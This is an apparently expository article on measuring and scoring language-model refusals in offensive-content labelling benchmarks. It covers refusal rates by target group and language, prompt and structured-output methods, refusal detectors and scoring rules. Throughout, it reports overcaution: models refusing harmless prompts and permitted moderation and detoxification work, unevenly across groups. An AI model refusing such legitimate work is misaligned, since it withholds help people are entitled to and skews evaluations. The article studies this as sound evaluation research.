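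Swearing seemed to matter less. Swear words appeared in about half of the refused Davidson tweets, about 60% of the refused ParaDetox texts and only about 20% of the refused HateXplain posts. Im and colleagues take this as a sign that the meaning of a post matters more than profanity. The HateXplain figure shows that models refuse many posts that contain no swear words, but these percentages are weak evidence about the effect of swearing without figures for how common it is in each full dataset. Neither the length of a post nor its grammatical complexity consistently predicted refusals.

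To compare the groups that posts mention, the researchers computed a ratio for each category:

ratio = (category's share of refused posts) / (category's share of all posts)

A ratio above 1 means that models refuse posts in the category more often than average. Averaged over the nine models and three English datasets, the ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. It was lowest for gender and sex, at 0.81. At a ratio of 1.63, a model that refuses 10% of posts overall refuses about 16% of posts in that category, though this is approximate because a post can belong to several categories.

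Llama 3.1 8B had its highest ratio for sexual orientation (1.39) and its lowest for gender and sex (0.79). All nine models were below 1 for gender and sex, so sexism benchmarks may lose a smaller share of posts than hate-speech benchmarks. This inference is tentative because the ratios come from rewriting, and the gender-related posts in these datasets may differ from those in EDOS or EXIST. In a mixed hate-speech benchmark, refusals following this pattern remove more posts about religion than about women, so a model's overall score partly reflects which targets are left.

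Group mentions and toxicity are hard to separate in real posts, since attacks on one group may be more vicious than attacks on another. The sentence-completion test with Llama 2 avoids this problem because its prompts are harmless and identical except for the name. The 7-billion-parameter version refused 22% of prompts with Muslim names and 2% of those with White American names, not counting harmful refusals. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 40% and 26%. Common Muslim names such as Mohammed and Fatima led to more refusals than rarer ones such as Shaheen.

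The groups most affected vary between studies. Llama 2 refused prompts with Jewish names almost as rarely as those with White names. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, however, Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless statements about Jewish people more often than those about any other group, at 16.3%, followed by statements about Latino people at 11.5%. The models and prompts differ, so a list of sensitive groups from one study may not hold for another model. It is safer to count refusals by target group on the benchmark itself, if the dataset records the target.

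### Differences between languages

Im and colleagues repeated the detoxification task in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Korean with five of the smaller models, including Llama. Refusal rates were highest in Spanish, above 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and lowest in Chinese, down to 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. Political ideology was the most over-represented category in every language except German, where it was race and ethnicity.

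Each language had its own dataset, so these differences could come from the posts rather than the language. The refused Spanish posts also contained more swearing than the refused posts in other languages. Still, a gap this large is a reason to count refusals separately for the English and Spanish halves of EXIST.

Another experiment used the same posts but changed their language. The researchers translated English HateXplain posts into Chinese with a separate translation model, had GPT-4o mini detoxify the Chinese text, and translated the result back. False refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. This is better evidence that language affects refusals, although translation may also have softened some of the insults before GPT-4o mini received them.

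Translating posts into Chinese before labelling them might reduce refusals without improving the labels. Im and colleagues suspect that refusal rates are low in Chinese because models are less sensitive to harmful Chinese text, since developers concentrate their safety training on English. If so, a model might also miss more of the abuse in translated posts.

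## Putting the question: free text, fixed labels or label probabilities

The way an evaluator asks for a label affects how often a model refuses, and some methods leave it no way to refuse at all. *QSTN* (2025), which describes software for giving questionnaires to language models, sorts the methods into three families. The model can write freely while a second step turns its response into a label, it can be limited to the permitted answers, or the evaluator can read the answer from its token probabilities. For a benchmark of offensive posts, this gives roughly five choices:

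| Method | What the score measures | What happens to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Free text and a parser | The labels a user would get in conversation | It appears in the output |
| Instruction to answer only yes or no | The labels a user would get after asking for one word | It can still appear |
| Stated purpose and definition | How well the model applies a given rule | It can still appear |
| Structured output | The label the model writes when it can write nothing else | It can't appear unless the evaluator adds it as an option |
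| Label-probability scoring | Which label the model makes more probable | It can't appear |

### Free text and one-word answers

Free-text answers show refusals as they occur in ordinary use, but they need a parser to extract the label. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to parse the responses of three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, reducing answers such as "yes, the text is toxic" to "yes". In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) searched each output for the permitted labels and accepted it only if it contained exactly one.

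One study tested three older models with 16 prompts per task. When the task was to label social media comments as toxic or not, over 99% of the outputs from ChatGPT and PaLM 2 were readable. PaLM 2's refusals came on a task that sounds safer, sorting news headlines into frames such as "gun rights". Only about a fifth of its outputs on that task were readable, and its accuracy of 62%, the highest of the three models, covers only those.

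Many evaluators add an instruction to keep the answer short. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used the prompt "Is this text hate speech? Only answer with one word, yes or no." Such an instruction makes the output easier to parse, but the model may not follow it. In the Danish study by Adl Zarabi and colleagues, the share of unreadable outputs depended heavily on the form of the prompt.

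Asking for a one-word answer can also make refusals hard to distinguish from a bias towards one word. De Grazia, Pastells and colleagues (2025), in *MuSeD*, asked models in Spanish whether transcripts of 400 social media videos were sexist, and told them to answer only "Sí" or "No". Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 51.3%, slightly below the 53.0% from always choosing the more common label. Its F1 of 36% suggests that it gave one answer far more often than the other. Refusals recorded as "No" could produce this result, but so could a bias towards one word. De Grazia and colleagues don't explain how they scored refusals, so the cause is unknown. Llama 3 70B scored 71.5% with the same prompt.

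### Stating the purpose and defining the label

The correct answer to "Is this sexist?" depends on the benchmark. A post that condemns sexism counts as a positive in EXIST 2023, but as non-sexist under MuSeD's annotation rules. A model can't infer which rule the annotators followed, so the prompt should include their definition. The prompt can also state that the labels are for moderation, which makes clear that the request is harmless.

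A prompt with a definition can bring refusals close to zero. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4, on 3,000 of the Davidson tweets. The system prompt described the labelling task, defined hate speech, listed short codes for the labels and showed an example. Only one of 756,000 responses, from Llama 3.1 8B, was unusable. When Im and colleagues asked models to rewrite abusive tweets from the same dataset, every model refused at least 2.7% of them. The two studies used different tweets and counted refusals differently, but the contrast supports the view that labelling provokes fewer refusals than rewriting.

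The labels were unstable despite full coverage. Reiter and colleagues varied whether the model labelled offensive language and hate speech together, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. On the same tweets, the share labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across models and designs. Llama 3.1 8B was also less consistent than the other models when the researchers repeated a run.

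Every prompt in this experiment contained the definition, so the results can't show whether the definition prevented the refusals. In the older tests by Atreja and colleagues, definitions made no real difference to coverage on toxic comments, but on the news headlines, definitions cut PaLM 2's share of readable outputs from 40% to under 1%. Atreja and colleagues suggest that several definitions make a prompt harder to follow. A definition of hate speech may also add some of the words that trigger refusals.

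Telling the model that it is a content moderator can also affect its answers, because this gives it a persona. Yuan and colleagues gave models Myers-Briggs personality types before asking about hate speech. Switching between one pair of types changed Qwen 2.5 7B's label on 63% of the Davidson tweets. A plain statement of purpose is probably safer than a role, and a small trial with and without the statement will show whether it changes the refusals, the labels or both.

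### Structured output

With structured output, the software blocks every token that would break a required format, and the model chooses each token from the rest. If the format is a single field whose value must be "sexist" or "not sexist", the model has to produce one of them. Coverage is therefore always 100% and does not measure the model's willingness to answer.

An evaluator can add a third option, such as "declined", to make refusals easy to count. But a model may then choose it for posts it would otherwise have labelled, so the resulting rate isn't the same as the refusal rate in free text.

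### Label-probability scoring

Label-probability scoring takes as the answer whichever permitted label the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it write freely. For a yes-or-no question, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, give a formula equivalent to

score for "yes" = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

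P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of the two words as the next token. The label is "yes" if the score is above 0.5. In practice, evaluators add up the probabilities of each word's variants, such as "Yes" and "yes".

Take the post "Woman driving, be careful!" and suppose that the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| First token | Probability |
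|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 |
| "Yes" | 0.06 |
| "No" | 0.02 |
| All others | 0.02 |

With greedy decoding, the model starts with "I" and continues "can't help with that", so the free-text answer is a refusal. Label-probability scoring excludes "I" and compares only the probabilities of the two labels. This gives "yes" a score of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75, so the predicted label is "yes", which matches the gold label.

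The formula assumes that the model will almost always answer "Yes" or "No", which isn't true here. The score would also be 0.75 if "Yes" had a probability of 0.0006 and "No" 0.0002, even though both answers would then be even less likely. Evaluators should therefore save the sum P(yes) + P(no) for every post. A low sum means that the label is based on words the model was unlikely to produce, though the cause may be a chatty opening such as "Sure" rather than a refusal.

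Many labels are longer than one token. *JET* (2026) gives the probability of each token in an answer given the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole label:

P(label) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × ...

A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each at most 1, so a long label such as "not sexist" can score lower than a short one just because of its length. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common correction, which raises the probability to the power 1/T for an answer of T tokens. Labels that start with the same token also need to be scored on all their tokens, since the first token can't separate them. It is simpler to use a different single token for each label.

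Hosted models often don't return token probabilities. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found them available for only two of the nine models it tested.

### "My Answer is C"

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether first-token probabilities match written answers. It covers six chat models that are now old: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. The questions came from two multiple-choice datasets. OpinionQA contains Pew Research Center survey questions, of which the researchers kept 414 about public issues. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects.

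For each question, they compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written response. They identified the written choice with a classifier fine-tuned on hand-labelled responses, which was 99% accurate, compared with 55% for simple string matching. They asked each OpinionQA question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and averaged the results.

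On OpinionQA, the two methods disagreed on 66.2% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals explained much of this disagreement, but not all of it. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time, and the 70B version less than 10%. These rates include cases where the model picked "Refused" from the listed options, so they aren't purely a measure of safety training.

The researchers also tried four instructions. One told the model to select an option, one asked for only a single letter, one told it to start with a letter, and one showed a sample answer. Stricter wording reduced the mismatch for every model except one version of Mistral 7B, but didn't eliminate it. The sample answer often made the mismatch worse. It ended in "C", and "C" was then Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

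MMLU has correct answers, so the mismatch can be compared with accuracy:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

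First-token scoring underrated the smaller Llama 2 models by six or seven points. The opposite happened in one subject, "moral scenarios", which asks whether described actions are wrong. Llama 2 7B refused every question in free text and so failed the subject completely, but first-token scoring still recorded answers for it. Of the MMLU subjects, this one is the most similar to labelling offensive posts, because the model has to judge conduct that somebody else describes.

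### What later work found

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, found that typos, swapped words and reordered options changed written answers less than first-token answers. The exception was Mistral 7B, whose two kinds of answer rarely differed. They differed most often for Gemma 7B, 56.8% of the time. Gemma scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token but 50.8% by text. It usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the first token held no answer. Reading a later token helped only slightly.

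Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) found that first-token scoring often matched free text on multiple-choice tests once they set the answer format by prefilling the start of the model's output (*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*).

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It used eight methods to make ten open-weight models predict people's answers to political surveys. Across 32 million predicted answers, structured output with a fixed list of options was best overall at predicting individuals' answers. The researchers advise against token probabilities, which did poorly with small models, partly because they more often gave no valid answer.

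Ahnert and colleagues also checked whether a model's choice stayed the same when the options were reordered or relettered. For models with seven or eight billion parameters, agreement (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.23 with first-token probabilities, 0.49 with structured output and 0.54 with free text that the model classified afterwards. They caution that these results may not carry over to benchmarks. Predicting a stranger's vote is also quite unlike labelling a post, so this is only moderate evidence for structured output.

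### What a forced label is worth

The case for forcing a label builds on Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. If something similar is true of posts, a model that refuses to label a sexist post may still distinguish it from a harmless one, and forcing a label could reveal this. In an older test on subtle hate speech, *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), label probabilities separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence did.

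Scoring forced labels is easier to justify for moderation than for chat. A platform can use structured output in its own system, in which case it receives the forced label. People who chat with the model never see that label. They see a refusal, which is no use to them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* makes a related point about confidence, which is that users rely on what a model writes and does, whereas token probabilities are mainly useful for analysing the model.

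More seriously, the probabilities may reflect habits of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. Forcing a much less probable first token barely changed how often it solved them. So a large difference in first-token probability need not mean a large difference in the quality of the response. If a refusal were the most probable opening, little probability would remain for "Yes" and "No", and their ratio may be mostly noise.

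The scores also tend to be overconfident. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* found that 65% to 94% of the probability scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o mini were above 0.99. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on eight tasks, including toxicity detection. The gap averaged 18.3 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 12.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Overconfidence matters when a platform uses the score itself, for example to send uncertain posts to a moderator, but it doesn't by itself change which label scores highest.

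Preventing refusals doesn't necessarily remove the caution behind them. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and Mixtral often labelled harmless statements as hateful when they mentioned sensitive groups or topics, such as a news report about vandals who targeted the home of Black women. Safety training may have caused this, though the experiment can't confirm it. If so, a model forced to choose a label may flag too many posts instead of refusing, which would overstate how much abuse there is.

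### Running two methods on the same posts

Evaluators should run free text and one constrained method on the same posts. Free text shows how the model behaves, and the constrained run suggests how well it can classify the posts it refused. On current evidence, structured output is the better default for the constrained method. Label-probability scoring is a reasonable alternative for anyone with access to the weights, particularly if they save the combined probability of the labels.

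Both runs should use the same copy of the model and, as far as possible, the same prompt. Otherwise a change in wording could explain the difference in results, as the findings of Reiter and colleagues suggest. This means asking for "yes" or "no" in both runs and blocking other outputs in only one.

The posts that the model answered in free text provide a check on the forced labels. Suppose it answers 900 of 1,000 posts this way. If the constrained run gives the same label on 880 of those 900, its labels for the 100 refused posts deserve some trust. If it agrees on only 650, the two methods are measuring different things and the forced labels can't replace the missing ones. Even close agreement doesn't prove that the labels for the refused posts are reliable, because models tend to refuse the more toxic posts, so those 100 may differ from the rest.

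### Base models and purpose-built classifiers

A base model is a language model before developers tune it for conversation and safety. Many developers of open-weight models release both the base and chat versions. Label-probability scoring suits base models well because, as *Look at the Text* explains, they follow instructions poorly and their free text is often impossible to interpret. If the base model separates sexist posts from harmless ones and the chat version refuses them, the chat version probably hasn't lost the ability altogether. But tuning changes much more than refusals, and a base model may need worked examples in the prompt, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure how much refusals lower the chat version's score. Some developers also alter chat models so that they no longer refuse, but these are different models, and their scores don't describe the originals.

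Purpose-built classifiers show how well a model can do when labelling is its job. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open-weight models that label text under a policy supplied in the prompt. OpenAI made them by further training its gpt-oss chat models, so each has a natural comparison:

| Model | Right under every policy supplied | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
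|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The gain is large when the model has to apply several policies at once, but only two to four points on the two public datasets. The scores don't separate refusals from wrong labels, so some of the improvement could come from fewer refusals. This is plausible for gpt-oss-20b, which had the highest refusal rate in the study of edited tweets.

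OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. On EDOS, Roy and Shrivastava's classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.83, which is a useful point of comparison. But a trained classifier has learned the annotators' habits from their labels, so a chat model given no examples can score lower even if it refuses no posts.

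## Recognising refusals in the model's output

To measure how often a model refuses in a free-text run, an evaluator has to distinguish refusals from answers and from other unreadable outputs. In a one-word labelling task, most outputs should be a bare label, so usually only a small share are hard to classify.

### Sorting the outputs

1. Save every raw output with the post's ID, the full prompt, any error code and the reason generation stopped.
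2. Accept a label automatically only if the whole output, apart from spaces and punctuation, is one of the permitted labels.
3. Sort everything else into the classes below, by hand if there are a few hundred outputs and with a detector if there are many more.
4. Have two people label a random sample without seeing the detector's result, which could sway them.
5. Report the detector's errors next to the refusal rate.

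The outputs in this table are invented. They answer a prompt that asks whether "Woman driving, be careful!" is "sexist" or "not sexist".

| Class | Example output | Label to record |
|---|---|---|
| Readable label | "Sexist." | sexist |
| Partial refusal | "Sexist. Remarks like this are hurtful, and I'd encourage more respectful language." | sexist, with a note of the objection |
| Refusal | "I can't help with classifying sexist content." | none |
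| Blank | An empty string | none |
| External block | An error code from the hosting company's filter | none |
| Truncation | "To decide whether this post is sexist, we first need to" | none |
| Format error | "Sexist / not sexist" | none |

If a refusal contains the word "sexist", a parser that searches for that word would read it as a label. When the gold label is also "sexist", the refusal would count as a correct answer, and a model that gave this response to every post would have a recall of 100%. Atreja and colleagues accepted an output only if it contained exactly one permitted label, but that rule doesn't catch the error when "sexist" is the only label in the refusal. A similar error can occur in Spanish, where the refusal "No puedo ayudar con eso" ("I can't help with that") starts with "No", a permitted answer to a yes-or-no prompt.

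Truncation can look like refusal when the output limit is low. A response that begins "I can't judge anyone's intentions, but" may go on to give a label, but a limit of eight tokens would cut the response off before the label. Models that reason first can use up the limit before they answer. Evaluators should rerun truncated outputs with a higher limit before classifying them.

External blocks need their own class, even though they are rare in some tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models through a hosting service. In 2% of cases they received an error showing that a safety filter had blocked the request.

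### Phrase matching and the typographic apostrophe

The refusal detector that takes the least compute searches each output for stock phrases such as "I cannot". It always gives the same result for the same output, but small differences in the list of phrases can change the findings.

Kashif and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able". Llama 3.1 wrote some refusals with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Programs treat these as different characters, so a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe misses "can't" with a curly one. On one of the study's two sets of prompts, the search found 71 refusals before the researchers converted the apostrophes and 91 afterwards.

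All 20 missed refusals were responses to prompts about North Koreans. Counting them raised the number of refusals for that group from 38 to 58 out of 60, while the number for Americans stayed at 33 out of 60. The ratio between the groups therefore rose from 38/33 = 1.15 to 58/33 = 1.76. Without the conversion, the two groups would have seemed to be treated almost equally.

The same detector also counted any response under 50 characters as a refusal. This rule is sensible for written explanations, but on a labelling benchmark it would count every "Yes" or "No" as a refusal. Kashif and colleagues avoided the problem by applying the rule only to free text, not to numeric ratings.

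A match is also more reliable when the refusal phrase opens the response. In a hand check of 67 matches from the other set of prompts, all 54 responses that opened with the phrase were refusals, but 4 of the 13 with the phrase later in the response were real answers. However, searching only the opening can miss refusals. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a search of the opening words found refusals in 53.5% of one model's responses to unsafe prompts, while WildGuard, an open model trained to label harmful content and refusals, found them in 97.5% of the same responses.

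Phrase lists can miss refusals or flag responses that are not refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 responses that two people had labelled. Of the responses the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) report that their list flagged half of 200 responses to requests from a cyber-defence competition, whereas three annotators found refusals in only 35%.

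That list included warnings such as "potentially harmful". Counting such phrases as refusals would be a serious mistake on a hate-speech benchmark, because "Yes, this post is potentially harmful to women" is an answer. Evaluators who borrow a list from another field should remove any phrase that a model might use to describe the post.

Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found apologies in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in only 0–4% by early 2026. A list built around "I'm sorry" would make the newer models look more willing to answer than they are. The two Llama 3.1 models in that study mostly gave short, formulaic refusals without explanation, so phrase matching should work better on them.

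### Trained classifiers and model judges

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of refusals. A model judge is a general chat model that receives the prompt, the response and a written definition of refusal. Both can recognise refusals whose wording isn't on any list of refusal phrases.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard with phrase matching on responses to XSTest. Wang and colleagues' *My Answer is C* addressed a related task, matching written responses to survey options, including "Refused". The table gives each method's agreement with human labels.

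| Test | Phrase or pattern matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My Answer is C* | 55% | 99% | 35% with no examples, 72% with four |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% | 96.3% | not reported |

The pattern in *My Answer is C*, a capital letter followed by a full stop, was right for only 25% of responses from Llama 2 7B, the model that refused most. A written refusal usually contains no option letter. The judge was a version of Mistral 7B, so its poor result is weak evidence about current models. The classifier was the same model fine-tuned on about 1,000 labelled responses, and a version trained on only 80 was already about 97% accurate. Labelling 80 outputs takes perhaps an hour, so this is realistic for a large benchmark. But the training and test responses came from the same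 models and the same kind of question, so the 99% accuracy shouldn't be expected on new models or other kinds of question.

The measured refusal rate can depend more on the detector than on the model. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same Phi-3 responses to the safe XSTest questions with phrase matching, which gave a false refusal rate of 14.0%, and with a Qwen judge, which gave 2.0%. When the prompt included a safety policy, the rates were 98.8% and 33.2%. The judge can also mislabel responses, but two papers that used different detectors could report a sevenfold difference in refusals for identical responses.

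*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) rejects Llama Guard and similar filters as tools for measuring false refusals. They check whether text is harmful, and a polite refusal is harmless, so even an accurate filter would not flag it.

Judges can also fail. In the study by Li and colleagues, the judge refused to classify 0.5% of the responses. The evaluation code described in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) counts a response as "not a refusal" whenever the detector's output lacks the expected phrase, and it doesn't log the failure. Such failures could be more common on a hate-speech benchmark, where the judge also has to read the offensive post, and they would lower the measured refusal rate, so they should be counted separately.

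A judge's labels can also change from one pass to the next. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) had a judge label 4.2 million training examples five times for noncompliance, a broad class that includes saying that a question has no answer. Between 52% and 60% of the examples flagged in any one pass were not flagged in all five. Repeating the judgement helps find borderline outputs for a person to read, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. The choice of judge also mattered, as a second model with the same instructions found only 8.7% of the noncompliant responses in a human-labelled set.

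### Answers that look like refusals

For *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. They detected refusals with a phrase list followed by a small Gemma 3 judge. Three annotators then read 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals, and at least two annotators found a real answer in 136 of the responses (27.2%). The annotators agreed almost perfectly, so differences in personal judgement don't explain this result.

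Some of these responses began with a disclaimer that the model had no survey data but then gave an estimate. Others began with a refusal to give a personal opinion but then gave the requested value as an illustration. A third group was written in the voice of an AI assistant, although the prompt had asked for a local resident's view. On a sexism benchmark, the equivalent would be "I can't speak for everyone, but this would usually count as sexist". Counting this as a refusal discards a usable label.

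The labelling errors mainly affected two models. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. After they corrected the labels, this gap shrank from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9 for a small version of Fanar, and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya Expanse 8B. Both models tend to write long, hedged responses. The gaps for the other 24 models changed little or grew slightly, so applying an average correction to every model would have overcorrected most of them and greatly undercorrected Fanar.

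### Full, partial and no compliance

Researchers who separate such responses from plain refusals use three classes but define them differently. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted responses into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. They counted a response that does the task but adds a disclaimer or ethical remarks as a partial refusal. Li and colleagues used full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judged only what the model delivered, not what it said it would do, so a complete answer with a lecture attached is full compliance. *Which Words a Model Fears* records only whether the response contains a sentence in which the assistant says it can't or won't do the task.

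Applied to three invented outputs, these definitions give quite different results:

| Output | Khorramrouz and Levy | Li and colleagues | *Which Words a Model Fears* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sexist. Please speak about others with respect." | Partial refusal | Full compliance | Not a refusal |
| "I can't label posts like this, but it would count as sexist." | Partial refusal | Full compliance | Refusal |
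| "This is a sensitive topic, and context matters." | Unclear | Non-compliance | Not a refusal |

The third output contains nothing the evaluator can score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has a written rule that counts such an empty deflection as a refusal, because the user receives no answer.

Annotators agree much less on partial refusals than on plain ones. Two annotators from outside the research team labelled 500 responses for Khorramrouz and Levy and agreed on 95.8% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But 86% of the responses were plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. On partial refusals, agreement was only 48.6%, and the automatic classifier found 41.7% of them.

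In the study by Li and colleagues, two annotators had a kappa of 1.0 on 100 responses, and the judge matched the agreed labels 95% of the time. It is probably easier to judge what the model delivered than whether its tone amounts to a partial refusal. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Li's annotators had co-written the paper and refined the rules over three rounds of practice. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which separates responses that help, deflect or refuse outright, reports a kappa of 0.88 between its two reviewers.

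The simplest approach for a labelling benchmark is to record whether each output contains a readable label and whether the model objected. An output with both is a partial refusal, and one with only an objection is a refusal. An output with neither is blank, blocked, truncated or incorrectly formatted. Anyone who prefers different categories can then regroup most of the outputs without rereading them.

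### Correcting the refusal rate for detector error

Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it flags, and specificity is the share of other outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. The measured refusal rate mixes correct flags with false ones:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from epidemiology that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model judges:

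true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Which Words a Model Fears* reports that the best of seven detectors agreed with human labels on 95% of 2,250 XSTest responses, with a sensitivity of 0.959 and a specificity of 0.942. If a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity flagged 120 of 1,000 outputs, the measured refusal rate would be 12%, but the true rate would be (0.12 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.959 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.062 / 0.901, or 6.9%. The model would have refused about 69 times. The detector would have found 66 of these refusals, missed 3 and wrongly flagged 54 other outputs, so almost half of its flags would be wrong.

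False flags matter most when refusals are rare. With a specificity of 0.942, the detector would flag 5.8% of the outputs of a model that never refused, and correcting any measured rate below 5.8% for false flags gives a negative estimate. Most models that Sun and colleagues tested on hateful posts refused under 1% of the time, far too rarely for this detector to measure. At such rates, the evaluator should read every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

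The correction is also sensitive to small errors in the specificity. In the example above, a specificity of 0.92 would give a true rate of 4.6%, and 0.96 would give 8.7%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the same formula to a different kind of judge. On one dataset, the specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

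The calculation also depends on how the evaluator draws the hand-checked sample. The totals that Campbell and colleagues published for their 200 responses imply that the phrase list missed 5 of 70 refusals and wrongly flagged 35 of 130 other responses, giving a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.73. Combining these with the study's overall measured rate of 12.2% produces a true rate of about −22%, which is impossible.

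They describe the sample as random, but the list flagged 50% of it and only 12.2% of all responses, so it can't represent the whole set. If they in fact checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, a different formula applies:

true rate = share flagged × share of checked flags that are refusals + share unflagged × share of checked non-flags that are refusals

This gives 0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 = 12.3%, almost exactly the measured rate, because the missed refusals offset the false flags. This method is better for most evaluators because it guarantees enough flagged outputs in the sample even when refusals are rare, and it can't produce a negative rate.

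Either correction needs a separate hand-checked sample for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied judges that mark answers right or wrong. One judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for a useless judge, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Using the judge's error rates on one model to correct both models' scores could reverse the comparison and give a confidence interval that made the wrong result look certain. The Fanar result suggests that the accuracy of refusal detectors also varies by model.

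The corrected rate should have an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the detector's error rates and the test items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by simulation. Each round resamples the test data, draws new values of sensitivity and specificity based on the hand-checked counts, and applies the formula again. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

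## Turning refusals into a score

The scoring rule can change a result a great deal. In the invented example below, the same outputs from a single model give an F1 ranging from 0.556 to 0.815, depending on the rule.

The benchmark has 1,000 posts, 300 of them sexist. The model refuses 150 posts and labels the rest:

| | Labelled not sexist | Labelled sexist | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label not sexist | 603 | 67 | 30 |
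| Gold label sexist | 27 | 153 | 120 |

Coverage is 85% overall, but 96% for the harmless posts and only 60% for the sexist ones.

### The four rules

The formula for F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2 × (sexist posts correctly flagged) / (all posts flagged + all sexist posts)

- If the evaluator drops the refused posts, the model has flagged 220 posts, 153 of them correctly, and 180 sexist posts remain. F1 is 306 / (220 + 180) = 0.765.
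- If refusals count as "not sexist", the model has still flagged 220 posts, but all 300 sexist posts are back in the test. F1 is 306 / (220 + 300) = 0.588.
- If refusals count as "sexist", the model has flagged 370 posts, 273 of them correctly. F1 is 546 / (370 + 300) = 0.815.
- If refusals count as errors, each refused post gets the opposite of its gold label. The 30 harmless posts become false alarms and the 120 sexist posts become misses. F1 is 306 / (250 + 300) = 0.556.

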